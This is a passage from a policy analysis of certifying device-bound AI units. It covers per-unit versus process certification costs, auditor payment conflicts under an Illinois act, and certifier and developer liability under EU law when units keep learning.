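If a certificate cost $10,000 and lasted six months, certifying the 20 living-neuron computers in Singapore would cost $400,000 a year, and certifying the planned fleet of 1,000 would cost $20 million a year. Giving all 1,000 a full AAL-1 evaluation would cost at least $300 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, although evaluators could reuse much of their preparation. A $1 million audit of the process would cost $1,000 per unit.

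Module G is realistic for a dozen units and avoids arguments about whether they conform to a type. A larger fleet would need process certification, a short test of every unit, and a much deeper evaluation of a random sample. If evaluators found a serious fault in the sample, the regulator could return to examining units individually, as the FAA did with Boeing. Where the possible harm was too great to rely on a short test, the certificate could restrict what units outside the sample may do.

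### Who pays, and who is liable?

After any combination of EU modules, the manufacturer must declare on its own responsibility that the product conforms, even if a notified body tested every unit. A developer of device-bound AI would therefore remain responsible whether the certificate covered the design, the process or the unit.

The developer would normally pay for design and process approval and spread the cost over its sales. The price of a unit could also include its first certificate. The owner might pay for later ones, as aircraft owners pay for inspections, especially if the unit has learned from the owner's data. Having to pay would discourage owners from choosing thorough tests, so a regulator would have to set the minimum level of testing.

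Whoever pays an auditor may also influence it. Illinois forbids developers from making payment depend on the audit's results, and forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could still go easy on a client to win future work, and they recommend research into other ways of paying auditors. Frequent unit certificates could make this problem worse by giving the auditor a steady income from one developer.

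Certifiers can also face claims, but the law is unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case about the PIP implants, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland that year, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. A certifier of individual AI units might be more exposed to claims than a certifier of a process, because an injured person could point to a certificate for the specific device that caused the harm.

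If the unit has learned since its test, the certifier could argue that it has become a different device. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. A bank that retrained a certified unit on its own records might therefore take over the developer's liability. Liability would be less likely to shift if the unit had only learned from ordinary use, as the developer designed it to.

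The Illinois Act would help an injured person less. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act and that it expressly creates no private right to sue. A victim would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and a court might treat the yearly audit as evidence of the developer's care. The audit report would be weaker evidence in a dispute over one unit if the auditor had examined only the company's procedures.
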